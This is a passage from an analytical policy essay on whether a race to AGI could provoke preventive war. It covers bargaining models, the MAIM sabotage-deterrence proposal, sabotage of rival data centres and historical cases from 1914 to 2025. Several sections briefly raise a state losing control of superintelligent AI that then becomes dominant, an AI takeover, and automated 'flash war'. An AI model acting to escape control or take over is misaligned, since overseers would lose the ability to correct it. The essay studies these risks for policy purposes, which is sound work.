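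Suppose a leader wants a concession worth 10 to it. The concession would threaten the follower's survival, which is worth 100 to the follower, and each side would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Each side can give in, or it can stand firm and either win the dispute or suffer a war. A side that would gain V by winning and lose C in a war should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below V/(V + C). That limit is about 1% for the leader and 9% for the follower, so the follower should accept a higher risk of war than the leader.

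If better defences halved the leader's losses to 500, its limit would rise to only 2%. It would have to cut its losses by 90% to accept as much risk as the follower. But if the two sides were disputing an island worth 10 to each, any reduction in the leader's losses would give it the advantage. An AI lead could therefore help its holder in smaller disputes long before it could force a nuclear rival to surrender. This fits Fearon's view that the first states to exploit AGI on the battlefield might gain territory of marginal value.

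### Why belief may matter more than fact

Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a government may attack because it thinks its rival will soon be capable of one. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in his chapter of the same collection, arguing that what leaders expect from AGI matters more for stability than what AGI can do or how soon it will arrive. Similarly, American fear of an Iraqi bomb helped lead to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

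Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a planned first strike just because its chances have improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side has a reason to strike first because it fears the other will. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that even unjustified worries could make states quick to fire.

AI makes such fears hard to dispel. Nobody can count it like missiles, and tests of its abilities are often unreliable, so both sides may expect to win the same war. A hidden cyberattack could also leave a state unaware that its forces no longer work. A government that fears losing its weapons may let computers make more of the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. According to *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018),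 RAND researchers judged in a paper that AI-controlled doomsday machines were unlikely, but they feared that AI would encourage humans to take potentially apocalyptic risks.

A rival's beliefs about AI can also keep it from attacking. Mueller suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first, learn how it was done through espionage, and then try to use the technology better. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. This doubt makes an attack less likely while it lasts. But if Chinese leaders changed their minds only when an American project was close to success, they would have little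 time to do anything except attack or give in.

Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He admits that Washington has limited influence over such talk, because AI companies make dramatic claims to attract investment. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes a related dilemma. Politicians can prepare for powerful AI only if they understand it, but the better they understand its potential, the more reason they may see to attack a rival that is building it. Keeping quiet would not solve this, since foreign governments can read the companies' claims.

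### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in her chapter that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states will know that something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A longer period of uncertainty allows more chances for a disastrous mistake, so she thinks fast progress could be safer than slow progress, provided that governments can see roughly what their rivals are doing.

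Kreps also expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a set of sanctions, and rivals whose systems gave similar forecasts would be less likely to surprise each other. The systems could share technical standards without sharing secrets. She acknowledges that a state might choose secrecy because it hoped to gain from it, and that AGI could reinforce leaders' mistaken assumptions if they trusted it too much.

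Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in his chapter that speed itself creates risk, and that competition leads companies to neglect safety and security. They now give outside testers days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier some held models back for many months. The three leading American developers all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if their rivals do. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, and a strike by a state that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop hotlines and arms control, but AI could change the balance of power within months.

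Kreps and Brundage also disagree about when AGI will come. Kreps assumes it is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. A long period of uncertainty is a reasonable worry if Kreps is right about the date, but much less so if Brundage is.

Bargaining theory gives more support to Brundage. A short race leaves less time for mistakes, but power shifts over fewer months, which makes a peaceful deal harder to reach. Kreps makes a good case for openness, but that case does not depend on speed. Rivals could develop AI slowly and still publish test results and report how much computing power they use. They would probably find it harder to agree on such measures during a hurried race.

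### Which side would attack

Mueller writes that an AI race could cause a war only if it gave a government a motive to use force and deterrence then failed. People tend to forget the second condition. Rivals have often hated and feared each other without fighting, and wars between states have been rare, especially since 1945. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because everyone can see how destructive they would be.

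Burdette and Demelash applied a set of variables that affect the pressure to attack to their three scenarios, and estimated that the probability of preventive war is low. The table applies the usual considerations in theories of preventive war to a follower and to a leader with a monopoly on AGI. Burdette and Demelash consider the leader more likely to attack.

| Consideration | Follower trying to prevent a monopoly | Leader trying to preserve one |
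|---|---|---|
| Size of the expected shift | Has to rely on forecasts of what AGI will do | Has seen its own AGI at work |
| Whether the shift would last | Might catch up later by copying | Expects to lose its monopoly if it does nothing |
| Timing | May not know how close the leader is | Knows its own progress but must guess the follower's |
| Chance that an attack works | Faces an opponent ahead in AI | Can use its AGI in the attack |
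| Cost of retaliation | Could be nuclear war | Could be nuclear war, unless AI has weakened the follower's forces |
| Alternatives | Can copy, spy, bargain or keep racing | Can improve security, bargain or keep racing |

The leader has an advantage in several rows, mainly because it is less likely to be fighting over an imaginary threat. It could still overestimate how long its monopoly would last after an attack. Rivals who know that AGI is possible have a strong reason to try again, so the leader might have to attack repeatedly. The last two rows help explain why the overall probability of an attack may be low. Both sides have much to lose from a war, and both have alternatives.

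The likelihood of a preventive attack depends on its form, which could be sabotage or a cyberattack as well as a missile strike. Mueller thinks small or subtle attacks are harder to deter because they seem cheaper and easier to deny. Sabotage may therefore be likely even if war is not, and a small attack can lead to a larger one. Patell and Guest note that authors differ dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is, and argue that increasing a rival's confidence in its own survival might be enough to prevent an attack.

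### The logic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. If any state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to open strikes on data centres. Since each state knows its rivals would do this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the superpowers are already in this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

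The analogy with mutual assured destruction is imperfect because MAIM requires a state to attack before its rival has done it any harm, based on what it believes the rival is about to achieve, rather than retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. The later essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their main objections, which are that the threat is not credible, that intelligence would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. MAIM can work only if it meets four conditions.

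**Rivals must be able to see each other's progress.** IAPS expects China to follow American projects closely and doubts that American developers can keep its spies out. But stolen documents may show what researchers are testing without showing whether it will work. Suppose the rival is close to superintelligence in 10 of 100 similar situations. If an intelligence agency raises the alarm in 8 of those 10 cases and in 18 of the other 90, only 8 of its 26 alarms (31%) are correct. In the earlier bargaining example with a war cost of 2, a state should attack if the chance of losing its position is above 26%. A state that followed this rule would attack after every alarm and be wrong more than two times in three.

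**Both sides must recognise the same threshold.** A government can see when an army crosses a border, but AI improves gradually, and the same model can serve a hospital, a bank or an army. A state that sets the threshold too low will attack ordinary commercial research, and one that sets it too high may act too late. Mueller points out that a public threshold also lets a rival safely advance to just below it. Brundage suggests a better-defined version, in which countries first agree on safety and security standards and a way to check compliance. A coalition would then threaten force only in extreme cases, such as a violation that clearly and imminently endangered international security. This would remove some of the ambiguity, but it requires the kind of agreement that MAIM is supposed to work without.

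*Promoting Stability* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to attacking first if the attacker has to cripple a whole industry, but a weaker one if it only needs to interrupt one leading project, which may rely on a few large sites. Even then, a short interruption may achieve little. If a follower is seven months behind and sabotage delays the leader by three months, the follower is still four months behind, and the leader now has a reason to protect its work better and perhaps to retaliate.

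**The attack must not lead to a larger war.** Open strikes on a nuclear power's territory are very dangerous, so a state would prefer something smaller or secret. But to deter a rival by threatening sabotage, a state has to show that it can sabotage the rival's project, and once the rival knows how, it can fix the weakness. The target also has trouble deterring small attacks, because it may not be able to prove who was responsible and a nuclear threat would be hard to believe. Threatening equal damage in return may not help either. As Mueller notes, a state that is losing the race might gladly damage both sides' projects if its rival lost more.

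The conditions also conflict. States that expect sabotage will hide and protect their projects, which makes progress harder to see and attacks less likely to work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have considered leaving American AI facilities deliberately vulnerable to reassure rivals. Mueller doubts this would be easy, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to private companies that would have to agree.

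Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that rivals do not need perfect intelligence or an exact threshold, since nuclear deterrence has also worked with uncertain limits. They most want rivals to watch for the full automation of AI research, which could suddenly make progress much faster. They also consider the alternatives worse, because a state that expected a rival to dominate it permanently would be tempted to use sabotage even if no one had adopted MAIM as a policy.

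That last point is persuasive as a prediction, since a desperate state might well try sabotage even if its chances were poor. But the threat might not stop the leader. If the leader thinks the attack will fail, or that it can finish first, the likely result is both a race and sabotage. Nuclear deterrence can work despite uncertainty about a rival's intentions because the punishment is enormous and almost certain to work, whereas under MAIM the punishment is also uncertain.

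### Protecting AI projects and preparing to attack them

A leader that fears sabotage can protect its projects, threaten to retaliate, or make its lead less frightening to rivals. Mueller expects a sensible strategy to combine all three but warns that they can interfere with each other. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear while improving its ability to attack, and building weapons for retaliation may convince the rival that it is the one in danger. He favours measures that avoid such conflicts, such as spare capacity, quick repairs and better ways to identify an attacker. These pose little threat to anyone, though companies may resist paying for them.

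Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop this idea into a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and prepare to counter new weapons that a rival develops with AI. It would not need to win the race to be safe. The strategy borrows from the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their forces so that neither had to fire first. Its weakness is that resilience could also help a state seeking dominance by making its AI project harder to stop. Rivals might then attack before the protection was complete.

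In a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, considers the opposite problem of what the United States should do if China is about to reach AGI, though he does not predict that this will happen. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers in turn the periods when both countries are pursuing it, when one is close, when only one has it, and when both do. Stokes cautions that these periods may be hard to tell apart, because AGI could arrive gradually or without outsiders noticing.

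CNAS recommends that officials run a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might act to keep China from reaching AGI. It also recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, but it does not advise an attack. At an online event, Stokes said the extreme measures to prepare for included espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres. He wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others to begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

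He further recommends that the government track the resources going into AGI and when AI reaches important new abilities, which would also make a false alarm less likely. He wants it to keep American technology from helping China develop AI, but to open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda. CNAS expects rivalry to keep conflicting with the need for coordination, and wants policymakers to manage both.

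A planning exercise of this kind could show American officials how little a strike would achieve and how badly it might end. But Chinese officials who read about it might conclude that Washington was preparing to attack, and hide or protect their projects. Stokes's diplomatic channels would help, especially if the two governments discussed what each would consider an intolerable threat.

### War as one danger among several

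Besides war, Rendall and colleagues identify two other risks of racing for AGI. A country may lose the race, since at most one side can win, and the winner may not be the United States. The winner may also lose control of the superintelligent AI it has built, which could then become the dominant power. They expect a race to make this loss of control more likely, which is also an assumption in most race models.

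*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the same authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that the number of separate dangers matters. It lists five catastrophic risks, including preventive war and the misuse of AGI that works as its owner intends. If each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the risks may not be independent. The paper notes, for example, that reducing the danger of an AI takeover could increase the danger that people misuse AI. Some of the risks would also continue after one side had won the race.

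Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They therefore want the United States to improve AI safety, on its own and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that might not otherwise happen. They acknowledge Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike, but their conclusion would hold even if he were right, because secure nuclear forces that can deter a foreign government from attacking cannot prevent it from losing control of its own AI.

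## Historical cases and statistical studies

Governments have often had to decide how to respond to a rival that seemed about to pull ahead. Four cases from the twentieth century bear most closely on a race for AI: Germany's fear of Russia before 1914, the naval race between Britain and Germany, the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and American and Soviet consideration of attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Of these, only Germany's fear of Russia may have led directly to a war. Statistical studies cover many more cases but measure them more crudely.

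### Germany and Russia before 1914

Russia recovered quickly from its defeat by Japan in 1905. In 1914 it adopted a "Great Programme" that would enlarge its peacetime army by about 40% by 1917, and it was using French loans to build railways towards the German border. Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly enough to give Germany about six weeks to defeat France before turning east, so faster Russian mobilisation would ruin it.

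The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, said that the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still hope to win. Levy's *Preventive War* describes the logic of such wars as "better now than later" and adds that the particular quarrel is secondary. In July 1914 the quarrel was over Serbia. After the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum, with a German promise of support. Serbia accepted most of it but refused to let Austrian officials take part in an inquiry on its soil. Russia mobilised to support Serbia, and Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop.

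Germany's generals feared Russia's rearmament, but Germany did not ask Russia to slow it. One explanation from bargaining theory is that a Russian promise to stay weak would have been hard to believe. But nobody tried to make a deal, so the case does not show that one was impossible. Russia's response is also puzzling, because a state growing stronger usually gains by putting off a fight. Russia had backed down over Bosnia in 1909, and in 1914 its ministers thought another retreat would cost them their influence in the Balkans. The war destroyed both the German and Russian monarchies.

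Historians disagree about how much the fear of Russia mattered. Fritz Fischer argued in *War of Illusions* (1969) that German leaders had been preparing for war since 1912 because they wanted to dominate Europe. The political scientist Dale Copeland agrees in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that they chose war, but thinks they did because they expected Russia to overtake Germany. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely and stresses the risks that Russia and France took. In *The Pity of War* (1998), Niall Ferguson argues that Germany was rich enough to keep up with its rivals, but its tax system raised too little money to do so.

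Some of the evidence for a preventive motive is doubtful. Jagow wrote down Moltke's remark after the war, when Germans had good reason to present the war as defensive. Germany also passed up a better opportunity in 1905, when Russia's army was beaten and the country was in revolt. Fear of Russia probably explains why German leaders accepted the risk of a general war in 1914, but it does not explain the timing of the crisis. Ferguson's point is relevant to AI because it suggests that a state may feel doomed to decline when it could afford to compete.

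The main difference from AI is that Russia's growth was slow and easy to see. Germany could count Russian soldiers and railway lines and estimate when Russia would become dangerous. A government that fears a rival's AI has less it can measure, and the danger may be months away instead of years.

### The naval race after HMS Dreadnought

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was faster than older battleships and carried ten heavy guns where they usually had four. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, which far outnumbered Germany's. Critics complained that the navy had thrown away its lead and let Germany compete from a nearly equal start. But American and Japanese designers were already working on similar ships, so the old lead would not have lasted.

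Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge of Germany's naval programme, wanted a fleet large enough that the Royal Navy, even if it won a battle, would lose too many ships to hold off its other rivals. He did not expect to outbuild Britain, but he thought this threat would make it treat Germany with more respect. The danger was that Britain could destroy the fleet before it was ready. Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested this to King Edward VII, citing Britain's 1807 attack on Copenhagen, in which it seized the Danish fleet. The king thought he was mad. *The Copenhagen Complex* (1966), by the historian Jonathan Steinberg, describes how seriously the Germans took the possibility of such an attack.

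After Germany began ordering four large warships a year in 1908, the British government wrongly suspected it of secretly building even faster, and in 1909 Britain agreed to order eight in a single year. In early 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to look for a compromise. Germany was willing to slow its building if Britain promised to stay neutral in a European war. Britain refused, because Germany would be a much greater danger to it after defeating France and Russia. It offered only to stay out of any unprovoked attack on Germany.

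By 1914 Britain had about 29 of the new battleships and battlecruisers and Germany about 17. Germany had by then shifted more money to the army, partly because of Russia. Tirpitz had won no concessions, and Britain had moved closer to France and Russia.

Historians disagree about whether Germany prompted Fisher's reforms. Arthur Marder, in an older account, treats them as a response to the German fleet. Jon Sumida, in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989), and Nicholas Lambert, in *Sir John Fisher's Naval Revolution* (1999), give more weight to the shortage of money and to the French and Russian navies. Matthew Seligmann has since used Admiralty records to argue that concern about Germany came early. Germany's reaction was much the same whatever Britain's motive, so if Sumida and Lambert are right, a leader can start a new round of a race without having its main rival in mind.

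The Anglo-German naval race is an encouraging case about preventive war, because Britain could stay ahead by spending more and so had little reason to attack. Its shipyards and tax revenue gave it a lasting advantage, since they were still useful after its old ships had lost their value. American companies' computing power is similar, since they can use it to train the next model when the current one is out of date. However, the naval race produced a false alarm even though a battleship took two or three years to build in a yard that foreigners could watch, and AI developers can hide far more of their work.

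### Unconditional surrender

The peace of 1918 and 1919 left Germany able to rearm, and many Germans believed that their army had never lost. In January 1943, at the Casablanca conference, President Roosevelt announced that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender. He wanted to avoid repeating that outcome and to reassure Stalin that the United States and Britain would not make a separate peace. The demand addressed a commitment problem, because the Allies did not trust any promise a German government could make. Critics have long argued that it prolonged the war by giving Hitler's opponents in the army less reason to overthrow him. Others reply that some of them tried anyway in 1944, and that few generals would have joined them even if the Allies had offered better terms. Germany surrendered only after the Allies had overrun most of the country. Japan surrendered without an invasion,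 after two atomic bombs, a Soviet attack and an American message implying that the emperor could stay for the time being. The comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that even a small exception to a total demand can matter if it protects what the loser values most.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. American officials expected the monopoly to last longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, said it might last up to 20 years, and in 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

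The main American proposal of the period was the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union replied that nuclear weapons should be banned and existing ones destroyed before any system of control, and it insisted on keeping the veto.

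Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the last bomb was gone, American scientists would still have known how to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its weapons with no way to check what Soviet scientists were doing. The UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

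Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), blames both governments and argues that the American terms would have preserved the monopoly for years. David Holloway, who used Soviet sources for *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), shows that within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and that he had no intention of giving it up. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008) that the discovery of Soviet spying made Washington less willing to share control. Holloway's evidence makes it hard to believe that a more generous plan would have succeeded, though the American terms were still at fault for giving Stalin an easy reason to refuse.

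Historians also dispute what the American nuclear monopoly achieved. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders used the bomb against Japan partly to make the Soviet Union more manageable in Europe. If so, they failed, since Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Truman later claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Gregg Herken concludes in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that the monopoly made Washington overconfident and brought it few diplomatic gains. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but also less willing to compromise, since he did not want to look frightened.

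Some Americans wanted to fight the Soviet Union before the US nuclear monopoly ended or before the Soviet arsenal grew. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued after 1945 for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In 1950 the US navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned the speech. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that such thinking was more common among officials and officers than earlier accounts suggested. The government nonetheless rejected preventive war in a major review of strategy in 1950.

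Moral objections played a part in this, but so did the poor prospects of an attack. The United States had only nine bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 at the end of 1948. In 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but not to make the country surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

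This case is the closest precedent for Burdette and Demelash's view that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States had a nuclear monopoly and expected to lose it, but did not attack. However, it lacked a good chance of a quick victory, and under the bargaining model a leader attacks only when its odds are good enough to justify the losses. An AI leader might be in a stronger position because it could run thousands of copies of a finished model, whereas each early bomb needed scarce plutonium or uranium. But it would still face a rival with nuclear weapons, unlike Truman before August 1949.

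### China's nuclear programme in the 1960s

In the early 1960s the United States expected China to become the fifth nuclear power. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that President Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop it. The options included attacking the nuclear sites with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested.

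Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions as talk without serious intent. Gordon Chang's *JFK, China, and the Bomb* (1988) and William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) use declassified documents to argue that Kennedy's interest was real. The documents are better evidence than Bundy's memory, although a president can explore an option seriously and still reject it.

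The United States made no formal demand that China stop developing a nuclear bomb. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would do little to change the balance of power, because American forces would remain far superior, and that an attack would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested one the next month. In 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing to seek better relations.

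In August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. China already had nuclear weapons, though few means of delivering them, so Fuhrmann cites the crisis as evidence against Kenneth Waltz's claim that preventive strikes on nuclear states are hard to imagine.

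The Soviet demand was limited, since Moscow wanted China to negotiate over the border, not to disarm. Chinese leaders left Beijing for fear of an attack but agreed to talks, which began in October. Historians do not know whether the Soviet threat was a bluff. In a 2010 study for the American research organisation CNA, Michael Gerson argues that China took the threat seriously only after hearing of it through American sources. If he is right, a threat may need confirmation from someone with nothing to gain.

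Both superpowers in this case feared a much weaker follower that was acquiring a weapon they already had. A leader in AI might similarly fear a rival that was close to matching it. China's programme relied on a few large plants that satellites could photograph, but the Americans were not sure they had found them all. An attacker trying to stop a rival's AI programme would also have to find the copies of its models, which could be anywhere.

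### Whether the stronger side wins crises

In the 1969 crisis, the side with the larger arsenal got the talks it wanted. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) tested whether this is typical by examining 20 crises between nuclear-armed states. He compared each state with each of its opponents, which gave 52 observations, and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to achieve its goals. His explanation resembles Fearon's auction in risk, in that the superior side would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept a higher risk of one.

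A later chapter by Kroenig, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, also uses 52 observations and puts the difference at more than ten to one. If that is a ratio of probabilities, the inferior side succeeded less than 10% of the time. Each confrontation appears twice, once from each side, so this would mean fewer than three successes in 26 pairs. Judging two or three outcomes differently could change the ratio a great deal, and outcomes can be hard to judge. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles, which looks like an American victory, but Kennedy had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

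By contrast, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) that compellent threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states. A compellent threat demands that the target change something, such as by giving up territory, whereas a deterrent threat only tells it not to act. Sechser and Fuhrmann used Sechser's list of 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, and the result held after they adjusted for how states choose when to make threats. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing what is in dispute, and that using them would harm the attacker's own interests too much for the threat to be believable.

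The two studies cover different cases, so they do not directly contradict each other. Kroenig compares nuclear states with each other and includes crises in which one side was only defending its position. Sechser and Fuhrmann look only at demands for change and include targets with no nuclear weapons. Still, if nuclear superiority were as valuable as Kroenig believes, its effect should be clearest against countries with no nuclear weapons, where the superiority is greatest. Kroenig's best defence is that his theory concerns the risk of nuclear war between two nuclear powers, which is absent when only one side has the weapons. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal did find, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), that nuclear states more often prevailed over non-nuclear opponents, but like Kroenig they counted crises of every kind, not just demands for change.

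*Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2017 book, sets out a further opposing argument, that nuclear weapons may have influence even though states seldom explicitly threaten to use them, because opponents know the weapons exist. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, in *Survivability not Superiority*, return to Kroenig's question and, as their title suggests, give more importance to whether a state's forces would survive an attack than to their number. That would fit the definition of a decisive lead as one that removes the threat of retaliation.

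*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) offers a reason why some studies have found that nuclear weapons have no effect, while others have found some effect or a large one. Crises differ in how strongly each side is tempted to use nuclear weapons first and in how well leaders can control events, so a study that averages across crises will get results that depend on which ones it includes.

States also choose which crises to enter. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, argue that governments weigh their interests and strength before deciding to threaten, resist or concede. The opponents who remain as a crisis escalates are therefore likely to be fairly evenly matched, which can hide or even reverse the apparent effect of strength. Suppose a state has 100 disputes, and its opponent is weak-willed in 60 of them and determined in 40. An ordinary state has to make a threat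 in every dispute, and the 60 weak-willed opponents give in. A dominant state gets its way with 50 of the weak-willed opponents without making a threat. It then threatens the other 50 opponents, and the remaining 10 weak-willed ones and 10 of the determined ones give in. A list of threats would show a success rate of 60% for the ordinary state and 40% for the dominant one, although the dominant state got its way in 70 disputes and the ordinary state in 60.

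Sechser and Fuhrmann's adjustment is meant to address this problem, but any correction depends on assumptions about disputes that left no record. Their result is therefore good evidence that nuclear states cannot count on winning when they make open threats, but weaker evidence that nuclear weapons give them no influence. A leader in AI might likewise gain much from rivals who gave way quietly, but meet stubborn resistance when it first made an explicit demand.

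### When states attack nuclear programmes

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, tested what leads one state to attack another's nuclear programme. Their data cover every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that a state was more likely to do either if the two states had fought before, if the state building the weapons was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policy interests.

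The 2009 version of the study also challenges the idea that fear of retaliation or international condemnation holds attackers back. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps, states accept large costs if they believe a rival's bomb would seriously endanger them. Fuhrmann's own historical account seems to conflict with this. He writes that the United States decided against bombing China and North Korea partly because the military costs looked too high, and that India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. The findings probably differ because the statistics count attacks and serious plans together. Fear of the consequences may do little to stop governments from planning attacks but much to stop them from carrying them out. This distinction is important for AI because planning is likely to be much more common than war.

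Attacks on nuclear programs have been rare. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen since 1941 on countries without nuclear weapons, most during wars already under way. All the targets were undemocratic, even though several democracies also built or considered building the bomb. On this record, an American attack on a Chinese AI project would be more likely than the reverse. But a dozen or so attacks, many on Iraq, are a weak basis for predicting what two nuclear powers would do to each other.

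Success depended heavily on the number of sites. When Israel bombed the Osiraq reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007, each country had one main facility and was not close to a bomb. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi sites but missed others because it did not know where they were or that they existed. The Allied raid in November 1943 on the Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research set back production by only a few months. Fuhrmann considered Iran a difficult target because it had several important sites, but Israel and the United States still attacked it in June 2025.

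A strike may also encourage the target to hide its work. The raid on Osiraq destroyed the reactor, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to start a secret, better-funded weapons programme. Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection, and Iran's Bushehr plant, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s, was meant to generate electricity. A large data centre's civilian purpose would probably not protect it either if a rival believed it was training a dangerous model.

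### Expected power shifts and war

The hardest part of testing the theory of preventive war is measuring what leaders expected. A rival's strength in 1914 is on record, but the theory depends on how strong its enemies thought it would be in 1917. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) used a statistical model's forecasts of each state's future power in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war goes up, its rival becomes more likely to start a war now, which supports Fearon's main prediction. But the forecasts are not based on what leaders believed, and before 1914 Germans did not all agree about Russia's future strength. The error could be much larger for AI, where experts looking at the same systems expect very different futures.

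Schub (2017), in *Unfair Fights*, finds that an expected shift in power carries a higher risk of preventive conflict when the stronger side starts far ahead, because that side is more certain to win and would lose less in the war. Many scholars have thought that war is most likely when a rising state is about to draw level with the leader, as Russia was before 1914, but Schub finds that this situation is not unusually dangerous. He applies this to states that are beginning to acquire nuclear capability.

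Schub's finding gives Burdette and Demelash's argument some empirical support, since a state with a monopoly on AGI would start far ahead. It also fits Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s or China in the 1960s, though it was far ahead of both in nuclear weapons. In the 1940s, a war looked likely to bring heavy losses because of the Soviet army in Europe, despite the American nuclear monopoly. A lead in one technology is therefore not the same as a lead in overall power, and a gap of six or seven months between AI models would not by itself put two countries in Schub's most dangerous category.

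Pre-emptive attacks have been much rarer than popular accounts suggest. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter looked at 67 wars between states and classed only three as pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. His result is reassuring about the risk that human governments will rush into war for fear of being attacked first, but it tells us less about the risk of the automated "flash war" that Brundage fears.

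### Leads that can be copied

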